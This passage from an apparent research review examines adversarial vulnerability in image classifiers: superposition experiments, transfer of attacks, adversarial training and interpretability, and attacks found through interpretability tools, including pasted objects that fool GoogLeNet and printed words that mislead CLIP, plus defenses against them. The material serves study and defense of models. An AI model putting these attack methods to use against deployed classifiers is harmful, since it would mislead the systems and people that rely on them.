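A small example by Stevinson and colleagues shows how an attack can affect an unrelated class. Suppose class 1 has the direction (1, 0), class 2 has (0, 1), and an attacker wants class 2 to beat class 1. The attack follows the difference between the two directions, (−1, 1), which changes the evidence for class 1 by −1 and for class 2 by 1. If class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), its dot product with the difference is zero, so the evidence for class 3 doesn't change. If class 3 instead has the direction (0.71, −0.71), the dot product is about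 −1.4. The attack then changes the evidence for class 3 more than for either of the other classes, even though the evidence for class 3 doesn't affect which of those two has the larger sum.

Both versions of the example store three classes in two dimensions, so counting features and dimensions can't tell them apart.

Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with attacks found by projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps along the derivative and keeps the total change within the budget. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the match was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with 0 for random directions.

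This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In a linear network, the formula is the derivative of the difference between two scores, and the attack follows derivatives, so the two should agree closely whether or not any directions overlap. The match shows that the attack is close to the best one available, and the formula shows that the best attack uses overlaps wherever they exist, but neither shows that the network would be safe without overlaps.

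For that, Stevinson and colleagues removed the compression. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempts at any budget they tested produced an adversarial example. Every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. They then varied the number of classes per dimension and measured the share of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack:

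| Size of the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one class per dimension, accuracy is below 100% even though no attack succeeded without compression. Accuracy and attack success are different measures, and the percentages may also count inputs that the network got wrong before the attack or whose correct class changed. Other researchers who repeated the experiment also saw accuracy fall steadily at both sizes, but some of their values were quite different. With ten classes in five dimensions, they got 70.5% instead of 87.2%, using a stronger attack than the one in the released code.

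### Why attacks transfer

If the arrangement of feature directions determines which perturbations work, an attack should transfer between two networks whose directions are arranged similarly. The arrangements can still match if one is rotated relative to the other, because rotating all the directions together doesn't change the overlap between any two of them.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which inputs tend to be active together. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When they linked the classes in pairs, 33% transferred. When they placed the classes on a circle and made neighbours likely to be active together, nearly every network learned the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

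Ilyas and colleagues argued that attacks transfer because networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile features. In this task, all the networks have to use the same inputs as evidence, but the transfer rate varies from 5% to 98% depending on how they store that evidence. So learning the same features isn't enough for attacks to transfer, at least in a network this small. The two accounts are compatible, since in both the data determine what different networks have in common.

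### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody knows the true list of features in a real image classifier, so researchers can't count features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis instead trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a series of ResNet18 networks, some ordinary and some adversarially trained with increasingly large perturbations. With the same number of active features, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

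Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition makes activations harder for an SAE to reconstruct, because there are more features to learn, more of them are active at once, and they are easier to confuse with one another. A lower reconstruction error therefore suggests less superposition. But the error measures only how well the SAE reproduces the network's activations. Adversarial training might also lower it by simplifying the activations in other ways, for instance by confining them to fewer dimensions. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of an explanation other than superposition, which is a reason to investigate further but not a measurement of superposition. The experiment also changed only robustness and measured the effect on SAE reconstruction, because they had no way to change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on robustness.

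They also found that attacked images activate more SAE features. In the last part of ResNet18, an ordinary image activated 126 features on average, and an image attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351. With the one-step fast gradient sign method the number was only 128, so not all adversarial examples cause a large increase. The SAEs were trained on ordinary images, and they might need many features to describe any unusual activation. Still, the features seem to capture the part of the change that causes errors. In preliminary tests on another image model, Stevinson and colleagues replaced the activations of attacked images with an SAE's reconstruction of them, one layer at a time, and the model still got 89% to 99% of the images wrong.

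Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different result with another measure based on SAEs. They add up how strongly each SAE feature activates over many inputs and convert the totals to shares, p_i. The number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

F is 4 if four features have equal shares, but about 1.2 if one has 97% and the others have 1% each. Dividing F by the number of units gives the measure of superposition. In toy models, where the true amount of superposition is known, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

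Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes increased the number of effective features while making the network more robust. This happened when the task was easy and the network had spare capacity. On harder tasks or in smaller networks, the number fell. They saw both patterns across several types of network and three image collections. If superposition caused vulnerability in a simple way, adversarial training should always reduce the number of effective features.

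This counts against the general claim that a network becomes robust by giving up superposition. It doesn't directly contradict the ResNet18 result, because ImageNet is a hard task for a network of that size and a decrease would be expected there. F also measures how evenly a network uses its SAE features, not how much their directions overlap, so a network could in principle have a higher effective number of features arranged in a way that makes it less vulnerable to attack. F also depends on SAEs finding the right features, which is doubtful because they can find readable features even in networks with random weights.

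### Vision transformers with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues controlled overlap in real image classifiers by adding a narrow layer just before the class scores. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, on CIFAR-10 with 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions in this layer. The ten class directions have to overlap heavily in 2 dimensions but hardly at all in 10.

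For each successful attack, they looked at the classes that were neither the original nor the target. They calculated from the weights alone how much each class's direction overlaps with the direction of the attack, then used derivatives with respect to the pixels to estimate how much the perturbation had changed that class's score. If attacks follow the overlaps, the two sets of numbers should be correlated.

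| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Average overlap | Correlation | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

As predicted, the correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.16 as the layer widens. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it falls from 0.61 to 0.34. Lower accuracy in the narrowest networks doesn't explain the pattern, because the correlation for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 falls from 0.80 to 0.33 even though its accuracy stays above 94% at every width.

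However, some of this follows from the set-up. When a network calculates ten scores from two numbers, no perturbation can change one score without changing most of the others, and the weights largely determine how those others change. When the directions hardly overlap, there is little overlap for the pushes to correlate with. The result confirms that overlap in the last layer shapes attacks on a real classifier, but it doesn't measure how much of its vulnerability comes from overlap.

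The last column bears more directly on that. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 dimensions removed about four fifths of the overlap, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Under these attacks, which could change each pixel value by at most 2/255, the narrowest network kept about 20% of its ordinary accuracy and the widest about 15%, so by that measure the network with the least overlap was no harder to fool.

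The narrower networks made more errors on images with blur, noise or simulated bad weather, with accuracy falling from 77.2% to 50.2%. Accuracy under attack hardly changed, so Stevinson and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability isn't simply a result of reduced capacity. That seems right, but the same results make it hard to attribute the vulnerability to overlap between features in the last layer. Features may still overlap in earlier layers, since the experiment didn't control or measure overlap there.

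Activations can become confined to a few dimensions even in a network without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues also trained 384-dimensional vision transformers with increasingly strong weight decay. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerabilities by accident. However, stronger regularisation made Tanay and Griffin's linear digit classifiers harder to fool. The transformer results show only that attacks follow the overlaps more closely, not that weight decay made the networks easier to fool.

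### Does overlap cause the vulnerability, or only accompany it?

Critics of the first toy-model result raised several objections, and the later experiments answer some of them better than others.

One objection is that the experiment showed only a correlation. A network that stores more features has more overlap, but an attacker also has more features to manipulate, which alone might make the network easier to fool. Elhage and colleagues, and Gorton and Lewis, changed the sparsity, which also changes the data. But Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser data should if anything make a network look more robust, because fewer of its outputs are active and able to respond.

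The best answer to this objection is another experiment by Stevinson and colleagues, who forced one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others during training while the rest continued to overlap. Attacks between the overlapping classes then did not change that class's inputs. An attacker could still have changed them, but without overlap this would not have helped the attack. Together with the results from networks that had a dimension for every class, this is convincing evidence that overlap itself creates vulnerability in the toy task, though the objection still stands for real networks.

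Adversarial training has been found to reduce superposition, but this may be because the network discards fragile features and has fewer left to store. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) repeated the toy experiment with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2, to represent non-robust features. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features, whereas ordinary training at the two highest levels kept all 100. Superposition could therefore fall whether or not overlap between features made the network vulnerable.

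Elimadi's design makes this outcome likely. The attack's budget is 10% of the average input length, or roughly 1 with these numbers, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attack could therefore erase any weak feature, so keeping it does little to help a network trained on attacked inputs. He also chose sparsity levels at which adversarially trained networks were already known to drop more features. The experiment shows that the explanation can work, but real features don't come in two such clearly separated groups.

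Another objection is that the measure of superposition can differ between networks that behave identically. Elhage and colleagues add up the squares of all the weights in W and divide by the number of dimensions. Doubling every weight would quadruple the result, but in many classifiers it would not change a single label. Defenders replied that this can't happen in the toy model, which uses the same weights to compress and rebuild the features. Doubling the weights there would make the rebuilt features about four times too large and ruin the network's performance. Elhage and colleagues also had a finer measure that doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, and it gave broadly similar results.

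The reply answers the objection to the original result, but the measure is still unsuitable for other networks, as Bereska and colleagues also point out. Stevinson and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the angles between class directions, which don't change when the weights grow.

The hardest objection to answer comes from a 2022 report by Huang and colleagues that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones. One might expect the opposite, because narrow layers have fewer dimensions and so might have more superposition, making them more vulnerable. Defenders of the superposition explanation replied that if two networks learn the same features and have the same total number of units, there is no reason to expect more superposition in the narrower one. Critics answered that each layer has to carry the information needed for the final answer, so a narrow layer must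 pack more of it into each unit.

Both sides are guessing about how features are distributed over the layers, and none of the later experiments settles the question. Settling it would require networks of different shapes with similar accuracy, attacks on all of them, and a trustworthy measure of how much features overlap in every layer. The experiments on vision transformers come closest, but they varied the width of only one layer, and widening it didn't make the network much more robust.

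### Sufficient, but not shown to be necessary

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. They expect superposition to matter most where capacity is tight and other weaknesses to matter more elsewhere, because an attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation.

Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition might be the primary explanation for adversarial vulnerability. They argue that it could account for all the main facts about adversarial examples. In their view, perturbations look like noise because they change many features that have nothing in common except an overlap with the target, and adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy because it makes a network give up capacity. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks trained on perturbed images with wrong labels can learn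 to classify clean images. Gorton and Lewis argue that this happens because a perturbation is a mixture of features that are useful in themselves.

That last explanation is possible, since an attack that pushes an image toward "deer" also raises the deer features. But in the earlier calculation most of the shift came from unrelated features, and a new network that learned to associate those with deer would gain little accuracy on clean photographs. How well it should do depends on the mix of deer features and unrelated ones, and Gorton and Lewis don't test this.

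The linear classifiers from earlier are the clearest reason to doubt that superposition is necessary for adversarial vulnerability. The model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s was easy to fool, even though it calculated only one score and so had no set of features sharing dimensions. Another cause is memorising wrong labels, which made Nakkiran's deep networks easy to fool.

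## Are adversarially trained networks easier to interpret, and do they behave more as intended?

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool by teaching it with images altered during training to mislead it. Researchers have repeatedly noticed that the inner workings of such networks also look easier to understand. These networks may rely on features closer to the ones people use, or they may only respond less to small changes, which would make pictures of their workings look tidier.

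### A single training step

The goal that Mądry and colleagues set is to keep the average loss low under the worst perturbation the budget allows. In practice, training approximates that perturbation with a quick attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a typical version for CIFAR-10:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change to each, moving no colour value by more than 8/255.
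2. Calculate the derivative of the loss with respect to each colour value, and move the value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change now exceeds 8/255, cut it back to 8/255. Do this ten times.
3. Adjust the weights so that the network labels the original images correctly and gives similar outputs for the altered ones.

The perturbations for the next batch are computed using the updated weights, so they always target the current network. An adversarial training step takes about as much arithmetic as running the images through the network 27 times, mostly because of the ten attack steps, whereas an ordinary step takes about as much as running them through 3 times.

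Goodfellow and colleagues had used a version of adversarial training that took less computation in 2014, with one step of the fast gradient sign method and equal weight on clean and altered digits. A maxout network's error fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on attacked MNIST digits and from 0.94% to 0.84% on clean ones. But when the trained network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

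### Clearer weights, gradients and visualisations

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the network's weights became "more localized and interpretable" in the same experiment. They judged this from pictures of the weights and did not measure it.

In a 2018 paper, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras and colleagues made a similar observation about gradients, the derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel. Plotted as an image, the gradient of an ordinary network looks like noise. Adversarially trained networks tend to have gradients that follow the edges and outlines of the object, which researchers call perceptually aligned gradients. Unlike large perturbations made against ordinary networks, those made against adversarially trained networks often produced an image that a person would recognise as another class.

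In another 2019 paper, *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom and colleagues altered noise or an unrelated photograph until its activations in a late hidden layer matched those of a target image. The result resembled the target when the network was robust, but hardly did when it was an ordinary one. Ilyas and colleagues used the same technique with a robust network to rebuild the CIFAR-10 images without most of their fragile features.

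Feature visualisation was also easier in robust networks. The search produced recognisable patterns without added constraints, so the constraints can't be what makes these pictures legible. This removes one of the main objections to feature visualisation.

Adversarial training doesn't remove the other problems. Geirhos and colleagues could still make a robust network's visualisations show whatever they wanted. Their theorem about extreme values is weaker for functions that change slowly, but robustness only limits how fast a network's answer changes close to an image. Two CIFAR-10-sized images of random noise are typically about 23 apart in L2 distance, so a guarantee within RobustBench's limit of 0.5 is very little help in predicting how a unit will respond to a quite different image.

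### Why the gradients look like objects

*Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation for why some networks' gradients make sense to people. Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible images. Most small changes to a photograph of a cat just add faint noise, while a few produce another natural-looking image, perhaps one with slightly longer ears. If a network barely responds to the noisy changes, they contribute little to its gradient, so the gradient consists mainly of natural-looking changes that people can recognise.

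Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary gives a simple example. Real data vary a lot along x₁ and hardly at all along x₂. A classifier that uses x₁ + 100x₂ has the gradient (1, 100), and only 0.01% of its squared length lies along x₁. If training against attacks cuts the second weight to 0.1, the gradient becomes (1, 0.1), and the share along x₁ rises to 99%. The share rises only because the second weight shrank, and the classifier uses x₁ exactly as much as before.

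Srinivas and colleagues also showed that an ideal classifier, which outputs the true probability of each class, responds less to unnatural changes than to natural ones. They found the same pattern in networks trained adversarially, trained with a penalty on large gradients, or smoothed by averaging over random noise. Adversarial training is therefore only one of several ways of making a network less sensitive that lead to similar gradients. Too much robustness is harmful, however, because the network also stops responding to natural differences.

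### Can training for stable explanations make a network robust?

If robust networks have clearer explanations, training a network to have stable explanations might make it robust. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* that this can work for certain attribution maps.

They mainly used class activation maps, which score each region of an image for a given class. The scores in a map add up to the network's score for that class, apart from a constant factor. Suppose a photograph of a monkey scores 8 for "monkey" and 2 for "fish". Before the network can prefer "fish", the two scores have to move by at least 6 in total. The entries in the two maps must then also change by at least 6 in total, since they add up to the scores. Boopathy and colleagues define the discrepancy D as half the sum of these absolute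 changes, so here D is at least 3. In general, for a correct class y and a wrong class y′,

D ≥ ½(f_y(x) − f_y′(x))

where f_y(x) is the network's score for class y on the unaltered image. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation. If training keeps D below it for every allowed perturbation, no attack within the budget can turn y into y′.

This helps explain a disagreement in earlier work. Some researchers had found it fairly easy to fool a network while leaving its attribution map almost unchanged, but they compared maps for only one class. In the monkey example, an attacker could raise the fish score above 8 without changing the monkey score or its map, so only the fish map would show the attack.

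Boopathy and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, penalizing changes in the maps instead of using the usual adversarial loss. They report better results than leading forms of adversarial training, especially against large perturbations, and say the method withstands a strong adversary. They ran the attacks behind that claim themselves, and a stronger attack could still lower the results.

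The proof also does not require the maps to be interpretable. It works because the maps add up to the scores, so limiting changes in the maps limits changes in the scores. Scrambling the regions of every map in the same way would make the maps unreadable but leave D and the guarantee unchanged. An earlier method by Chen and colleagues, which stabilises a different kind of attribution map, includes several common forms of robust training as special cases. Training for stable explanations is therefore closely related to adversarial training, and its success is weak evidence that understandable reasoning makes a network robust.

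### How robust are the best networks?

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the top robust network in each category. The last column shows the accuracy that robust networks lose on ordinary images, averaged over those for which Bunzel had a figure for an ordinary network of the same design.

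| Images and budget | Top robust network, ordinary images | Same network, attacked images | Best ordinary network, ordinary images | Average loss for the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

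The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the top scores did not change in 2025 or the first half of 2026. The four leading networks all use MeanSparse, which makes a network's internal features sparser after training. The leaderboard doesn't record whether this also makes the features easier to interpret.

Adversarial training makes networks much more robust on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network of a common design classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly but 0% under attack, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). It reduces accuracy on clean images moderately on CIFAR-10 but sharply on CIFAR-100, where the average network loses 14 points and the best one still misclassifies more than half of the attacked images. We would expect this loss if ordinary networks get some of their accuracy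 from fragile features that robust networks can't rely on. The loss isn't universal, since Goodfellow and colleagues saw none on MNIST.

The scores also cover only one kind of change at a time. Under a max-norm budget of 8/255, an attacker can change all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image slightly, for a total L2 length of up to about 1.7. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 exceeds the budget, although its L2 length is only 1, and the training objective doesn't require the network to withstand it. Bunzel also warns that results on corrupted images or unfamiliar data may differ.

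More computing power improves accuracy under attack, but slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% on attacked CIFAR-10 images with a run that took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They trained on 500 million images, nearly all of them artificially generated, compared with 50,000 in the original training set. From many smaller runs, they predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% however large the network and the dataset become. Reaching the human level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern AI chips. The exact figure means little after such a long extrapolation, but it suggests that scale alone won't be enough.

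Their estimate of human accuracy, 90.46%, is rough. Three members of the research team looked only at the 2,629 of 10,000 altered images that had fooled the network, and the estimate assumes that people would get the rest right. The images were also designed to fool the network, and people might do worse on images designed to fool people.

Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of these images as invalid adversarial examples, because people could no longer reliably see the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, most people made the same mistake as the network, for instance because a horse now looked like another animal. So in roughly a tenth of its failures, the network was reacting to a change that people also saw. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%, which still leaves a gap of 17 points.

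### Noise that a robust network accepts as a dog

Accuracy under attack covers only the immediate surroundings of real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues looked much further away. They started from random noise and changed it until a network gave some class a probability above 0.9. They repeated this many times and measured in how many directions the resulting images varied, using

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

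where each λ is the variance along one of the main directions in the set of images. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10. For real photographs of one CIFAR-10 class, d is about 10. For an ordinary network it was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, so almost any noise needs only a suitable small adjustment to become a confident "dog".

Across 18 networks, d was lower in those with higher accuracy under attack, but it still averaged about 250 for the most robust networks. The next table shows when the images became recognizable.

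| Network's accuracy under attack | Classes with recognisable images | d for those classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | – |
| 43.21% | none | – |
| 60.04% | dog, horse | 307, 289 |
| 71.07% | horse, dog, deer | 140, 133, 80 |

The search begins with noise that varies in every direction and stops as soon as the network is confident enough, so d partly measures how far the search had to go. The required probability of 0.9 also affects the comparison, because it is unremarkable for an ordinary network but unusually high for a robust one, which typically gives 60% to 70% to photographs it classifies correctly. Robust networks therefore needed more extreme images to reach 0.9, which may partly explain why some of these images became recognisable. Even allowing for both effects, a network that resists 71% of attacks still confidently classifies other images as birds or trucks when they look like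 noise to people.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this with a larger group of people in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from noise and altered it until one layer's activations almost matched those for a natural image. The network from that layer onwards responds to the resulting image, called a metamer, in nearly the same way as to the original. About 20 people in each experiment then sorted the images into 16 categories. If the network discards only information that people also ignore, people should recognise the metamers too.

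For ordinary networks, metamers became harder to recognise from layer to layer, and recognition was close to chance at the end. Many of the late-layer metamers looked like noise. Metamers from networks trained without labels, or trained to rely less on texture, were no easier to recognise. Adversarial training made metamers significantly more recognisable, but training on random noise of the same size didn't have the same effect. Late-layer metamers from robust networks were still harder to recognise than natural images, even though choosing from only 16 options makes it easier to guess what a badly distorted picture shows.

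This result qualifies the earlier one on inversion, which used nearly the same procedure. Images from robust networks look more like their targets, but people asked to name them don't always do so correctly.

Feather and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks that recognise spoken words. Perturbing an intermediate representation of the sound, modelled on the inner ear, during training gave more recognisable metamers than perturbing the sound wave itself.

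Metamers also seem to reveal a different problem from fragile features, which networks tend to share. When people couldn't recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either, so much of what makes a metamer unrecognisable is specific to one network.

### Legibility and intended behaviour

Adversarial training does more to a network than make its metamers smoother. Feather and colleagues made metamers for an ordinary network while penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. The penalty made the metamers easier to recognise, but not as easy as those from an adversarially trained network.

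A network's response can also be smooth in the sense that small changes to the input change the output only a little. This kind of smoothness explains much more. According to Srinivas and colleagues, clear gradients appear when a network becomes insensitive to unnatural changes in its input, and several kinds of training can achieve that.

Yet how robust a network is doesn't reliably predict how recognisable its metamers are. Across 26 vision models the correlation was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between adversarially trained networks and all the others. Among 25 adversarially trained networks it was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. The version that blurs its activations before downsampling them had much more recognisable metamers than the version that begins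 with filters modelled on the visual cortex. So general resistance to small changes isn't the whole explanation either, and nobody has identified what else adversarial training contributes.

Clear gradients and visualisations are good evidence that a network no longer depends heavily on faint patterns that people can't see, which is a step towards intended behaviour. But they are much weaker evidence that the network uses the right visible features. For example, an adversarially trained classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them could have a clear gradient that shows grass. A person could then notice the mistake, whereas noise might hide it in an ordinary network's gradient.

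## Can interpretability tools find failures that test sets miss?

A test set can reveal a mistake only if it contains the kind of input that causes the mistake, so photographs of cows on grass can't show that a classifier relies on the grass to identify cows. Someone who studied the inside of the network might notice the problem without needing a photograph of a cow on a beach.

This suggests a way to test the tools themselves. A researcher uses a tool to form a belief about a network, uses that belief to predict a specific mistake, and then gives the network an input that should cause it. A picture of what a unit detects can look plausible but be misleading, and inspecting it can't prove it wrong. But if a researcher predicts that a certain change to an image of a whale will make the network label it a shark, running the network shows whether the prediction is right. A mistaken belief would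 rarely predict the right one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes by luck.

### A baseball that turns a whale into a shark

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped what GoogLeNet's layers represent. For each map, they ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded one layer's activations at a random position in each. They arranged the million activation vectors on a flat surface so that similar ones lay close together. They then divided the surface into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and used feature visualisation to draw a picture of each average.

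They also estimated how much an activation vector h supports a class c, using

h · ∇ₕs_c

where s_c is the network's score for the class and ∇ₕs_c lists how fast that score changes with each activation. The estimate treats all the later layers as if they were linear.

To compare two classes, the researchers sorted the pictures by which class their underlying activations supported more. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark side looked partly like a baseball, and its activations supported "baseball" more than any other class. The network seemed to be using the same activations for the red stitching on a ball and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, a baseball should make a whale look more like a shark to the network. The researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to "great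 white shark". With a larger ball, it changed to "baseball".

The map also gave some idea of how strong an effect would be. In a comparison of "frying pan" and "wok", noodles appeared on the "wok" side, but closer to the middle than the baseball had been in the other comparison. Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan did have a weaker effect than the baseball had.

A single altered photograph could fool the network by chance, so Carter and colleagues tested sets of ten pasted objects, each on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The network switched to the predicted class for about two in five photographs, and for about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for the object. They also compared each object with a patch of random noise, because a pasted object might change the classification simply by covering the original subject, such as the whale.

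The paper acknowledges that patches optimised by a computer fool a network far more reliably than the baseball does. But they can work without anyone understanding why, whereas a person chose the baseball because of what the map suggested about the network.

### Words that CLIP reads

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learns to match images with text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) found that many of CLIP's units respond both to a thing and to its written name. In its summary of the work, OpenAI describes a unit that responds to pictures of spiders, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another unit responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. As this unit's responses would suggest, CLIP labelled a photograph of a dog as a piggy bank when dollar signs were written across it.

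To measure how often such attacks work, Goh and colleagues printed a short text at the same eight positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A linear probe on CLIP's activations then classified each photograph. Without added text, the probe classified 74.2% of images correctly.

| Text added | Intended wrong class | How the researchers found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | Inspecting units | 95.4% |
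| meow | Siamese cat | Inspecting units | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | Inspecting units | 36.4% |
| shark | great white shark | Trying out class names | 62.2% |

The researchers found the attack with "shark", along with "pizza", "rifle" and several others, by trying short class names one after another, which didn't require looking inside the model. According to the article, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read and proposed the attacks. Once someone suspects that CLIP reads, a simple search through class names is enough to confirm it. But inspecting the units led to the attacks with "meow" and dollar signs, which that search would have missed because neither is a class name.

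Other researchers have since automated the use of a unit's meanings to design attacks. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2025) describes each unit with a short list of texts and finds that many units combine unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. The researchers used these overlaps to generate many images in which a misleading concept pushes CLIP towards the wrong class.

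These attacks confirm that a unit's description can predict a mistake, but not that the unit helps cause it, because the added text also changes the activations of many other units. To test whether the unit plays a causal role, researchers have to intervene inside the model.

### Switching off the ability to read

Some versions of CLIP use a vision transformer, which keeps one activation vector for each patch of the image and a summary vector for the whole image. Components called attention heads copy information from some of these vectors to others. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that copy information about written words into the summary vector.

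They first trained linear probes on the summary vector at every layer. Probes for the object in the photograph improved gradually from layer to layer, but probes for the added word did badly in the early layers and improved sharply in the second half of the network. They then measured how much of each head's attention went to the patches containing text. A few heads, all in the second half, attended to these patches noticeably more than the others did.

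They switched off heads, starting with the highest-scoring one, so that these heads added nothing to the summary vector. They kept a head off only if this made the model more accurate on images with misleading text, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by one percentage point. The final selection never exceeded 10.1% of the heads. Accuracy on text-labelled images from 100 ImageNet classes rose by up to 22.06 points.

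Hufe and colleagues chose the heads using photographs with digitally added text, but switching the heads off also helped against attacks that used real writing. The heads therefore seem to matter for errors caused by text in general. The repaired model is worse at reading text, so the researchers recommend it only where misleading text is a bigger danger than missing useful text.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, looked for the connections between components that produce the error. A circuit is a part of a network that can produce a particular behaviour by itself. They ran pairs of images through CLIP, one with a misleading word and one without. For each connection, they took its value from the image without the word and substituted it into the run on the image with the word. If this hardly changed the score for the wrong class, they left the connection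 out of the circuit.

They then calculated v, the average difference that the word makes to a component's activations, and removed some of it while the model ran:

h − α · max(0, c) · v, where c = (h·v)/‖v‖²

Here h is the component's activation vector for one patch, c measures how far h points along v, and α sets the strength of the correction. The maximum ensures that the correction can remove the word's direction but not add to it.

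With large added text, the defense reduced the share of images that CLIP assigned to the attacker's class from 39.1% to 2.8%. Accuracy on the same images rose from 34.7% to 50.0%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Defending against another style of text, which the researchers call a bezel, reduced ordinary accuracy more, from 57.1% to 49.9%. Disturbing random circuits of the same size did not have the same effect, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the improvement.

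Żukowska and colleagues reduced the errors by intervening in early layers, where the probes in *Dyslexify* found little sign of the word. The two results may be compatible, because the probes read only the summary vector, while the intervention changed the vectors for individual patches. The word could be present in the patches early and reach the summary vector only later.

Both studies give causal evidence about text errors, but researchers had known about those errors since 2021. The tools helped locate and reduce this failure, which is easier than discovering an unknown one because researchers already had inputs that cause it. Likewise, in *Legible Failures*, steering language models corrected some mistakes of a known kind.

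### From an artificial patch to a real traffic light

Attacks can also suggest what a network has learned. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, searched for patches that would make a ResNet-50 see a chosen class in many different photographs. To avoid the fine patterns that a search over pixels tends to produce, they let it change only the internal activations of an image generator trained on photographs. They looked for the change δ that minimises the average of

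L(C(x with the patch made by δ), t) + R(δ)

C is the classifier, x is a photograph, t is the target class and L is the loss for that class. R penalises fine detail in the patch. The average covers many photographs, positions and small distortions, so the patch can't depend on the peculiarities of one photograph.

Patches that made the network mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles, which suggested that colourful balls next to a bee would cause the same mistake. But the patches might also have contained a faint pattern that people can't see, and that pattern might have fooled the network instead. To check, the researchers pasted an ordinary photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network went from 55% confident that the image showed a bee to 97% confident that it showed a fly. Nobody had optimised the traffic light to fool the network, so a hidden pattern made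 for that purpose can't explain the result.

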